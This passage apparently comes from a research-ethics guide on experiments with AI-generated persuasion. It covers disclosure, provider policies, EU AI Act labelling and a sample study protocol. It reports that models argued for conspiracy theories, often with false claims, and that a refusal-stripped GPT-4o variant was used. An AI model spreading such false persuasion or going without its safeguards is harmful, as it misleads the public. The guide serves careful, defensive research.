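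If a study finds a weakness in a working fact-checking system, the team should tell the system's operator before publishing, so that the operator can start on a fix before the weakness is public. Setting a fixed publication date prevents an unresponsive company from delaying the paper forever. Notice helps less with an open-weight model, because its developer can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

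### The model provider's part

Providers limit misuse through model refusals and usage policies for customers. Jaidka and Ahmed report that OpenAI's policies restrict generating disinformation and require customers to disclose when people are dealing with an automated system. Read literally, the restriction on disinformation could cover a researcher who generates false news to test a detector. Written permission from the provider would protect the researcher's account and give the provider a chance to ask about safeguards.

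Companies also publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for, and these frameworks differ on persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it mainly to usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but considered it too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Companies revise these documents often, so a research team needs to check the current versions.

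Refusals make misuse harder, but they can also distort research. The propaganda study by Jose and colleagues covers only three models because the others refused. In the study by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of about 20 points. The average falls to about 12 if GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory instead, is included with equal weight. The higher figure is a better estimate of what a compliant model can do, while the lower one is closer to what someone would get by picking one of the four at random.

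The models also differed in accuracy when arguing for a conspiracy theory. About 4% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Researchers limited to models that comply may therefore get a sample with an unusually high share of false claims. Those who use a small open-weight model instead may underestimate what an attacker with a stronger model could write.

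Removing a model's safeguards can prevent refusals, but it creates a more dangerous tool and is sometimes unnecessary. Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had trained not to refuse. It tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as did the standard version. Researchers should test the standard model first and report how often it refuses. If refusals prevent an important study, the provider could give an approved team temporary access to a less restricted model and log its use. This would give the provider some influence over research on its own product, so the agreement should protect the team's right to publish.

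### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has required labels on some AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that publishers must clearly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. People must also be told when they are interacting with an AI system.

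A separate duty requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The duty covers text, images and sound, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that describes practical ways to comply. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the deadline moved to 2 December 2026. Covert propagandists are unlikely to label their work, but text from commercial models may now carry marks that text from older open-weight models lacks. Anyone who combines text from both sources in a training set should check for this difference.

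The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a study with consenting participants, harmless claims and a good debriefing should fall well outside it.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A generator built only for laboratory tests may therefore fall outside the Act. Using a commercial chatbot in an experiment probably does not make it exempt, because it was not built solely for research. A separate exemption for testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A European team that wanted to hide whether participants were talking to a person or a model would need legal advice,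 and data protection law would apply in any case.

### A protocol for a modest study

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a two-minute lesson on appeals to popularity helps people judge claims. The team needs the same claims with and without the technique, which archived propaganda would not provide. If a language model wrote both versions about trivial subjects, any false beliefs participants kept afterwards would be harmless, though the study would not show whether the lesson works on real propaganda.

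1. **Material.** The team writes a one-page fact sheet about an invented town, then 12 statements that agree with it and 12 that contradict it. One false statement gives the wrong opening date for the town's museum.
2. **Generation.** A model on a university computer adds an appeal to popularity to half of the true statements and half of the false ones. Two reviewers compare every version with the fact sheet and discard any whose truth has changed. The team logs the model, instructions and decisions.
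3. **Review and consent.** The ethics committee sees the actual statements and the debriefing. The consent form explains that an AI helped write the material, that some statements are false, and that some wording may be manipulative. It does not name the technique.
4. **Test.** The team randomly gives 600 adults either the lesson or an unrelated text. They read the fact sheet, then rate their belief in six true and six false statements, chosen at random for each person, from 0 to 10. The main result is the lesson's effect on discernment.
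5. **Debriefing.** Participants see each false statement they rated next to the correct fact, with an explanation of why popularity is not evidence. They confirm that they have understood.
6. **Follow-up.** A week later, participants rate all 12 false statements, including the six they have not seen before. If the debriefing worked, they should believe the two sets equally little. Suppose 480 people return and the difference between their two average ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error is then 2/√480, or about 0.09, so an average difference of about 0.18 would be enough to stand out from chance. A final page corrects all 12 statements. If the debriefing failed, the team sends a fuller correction and reports the failure.
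7. **Release.** The team publishes the fact sheet, statements, lesson, instructions and anonymous results, with a notice that the town is fictional and an AI wrote some of the wording. Nothing here needs vetted access. That would change if the team had generated many versions of each false statement and kept the ones that misled the most people.
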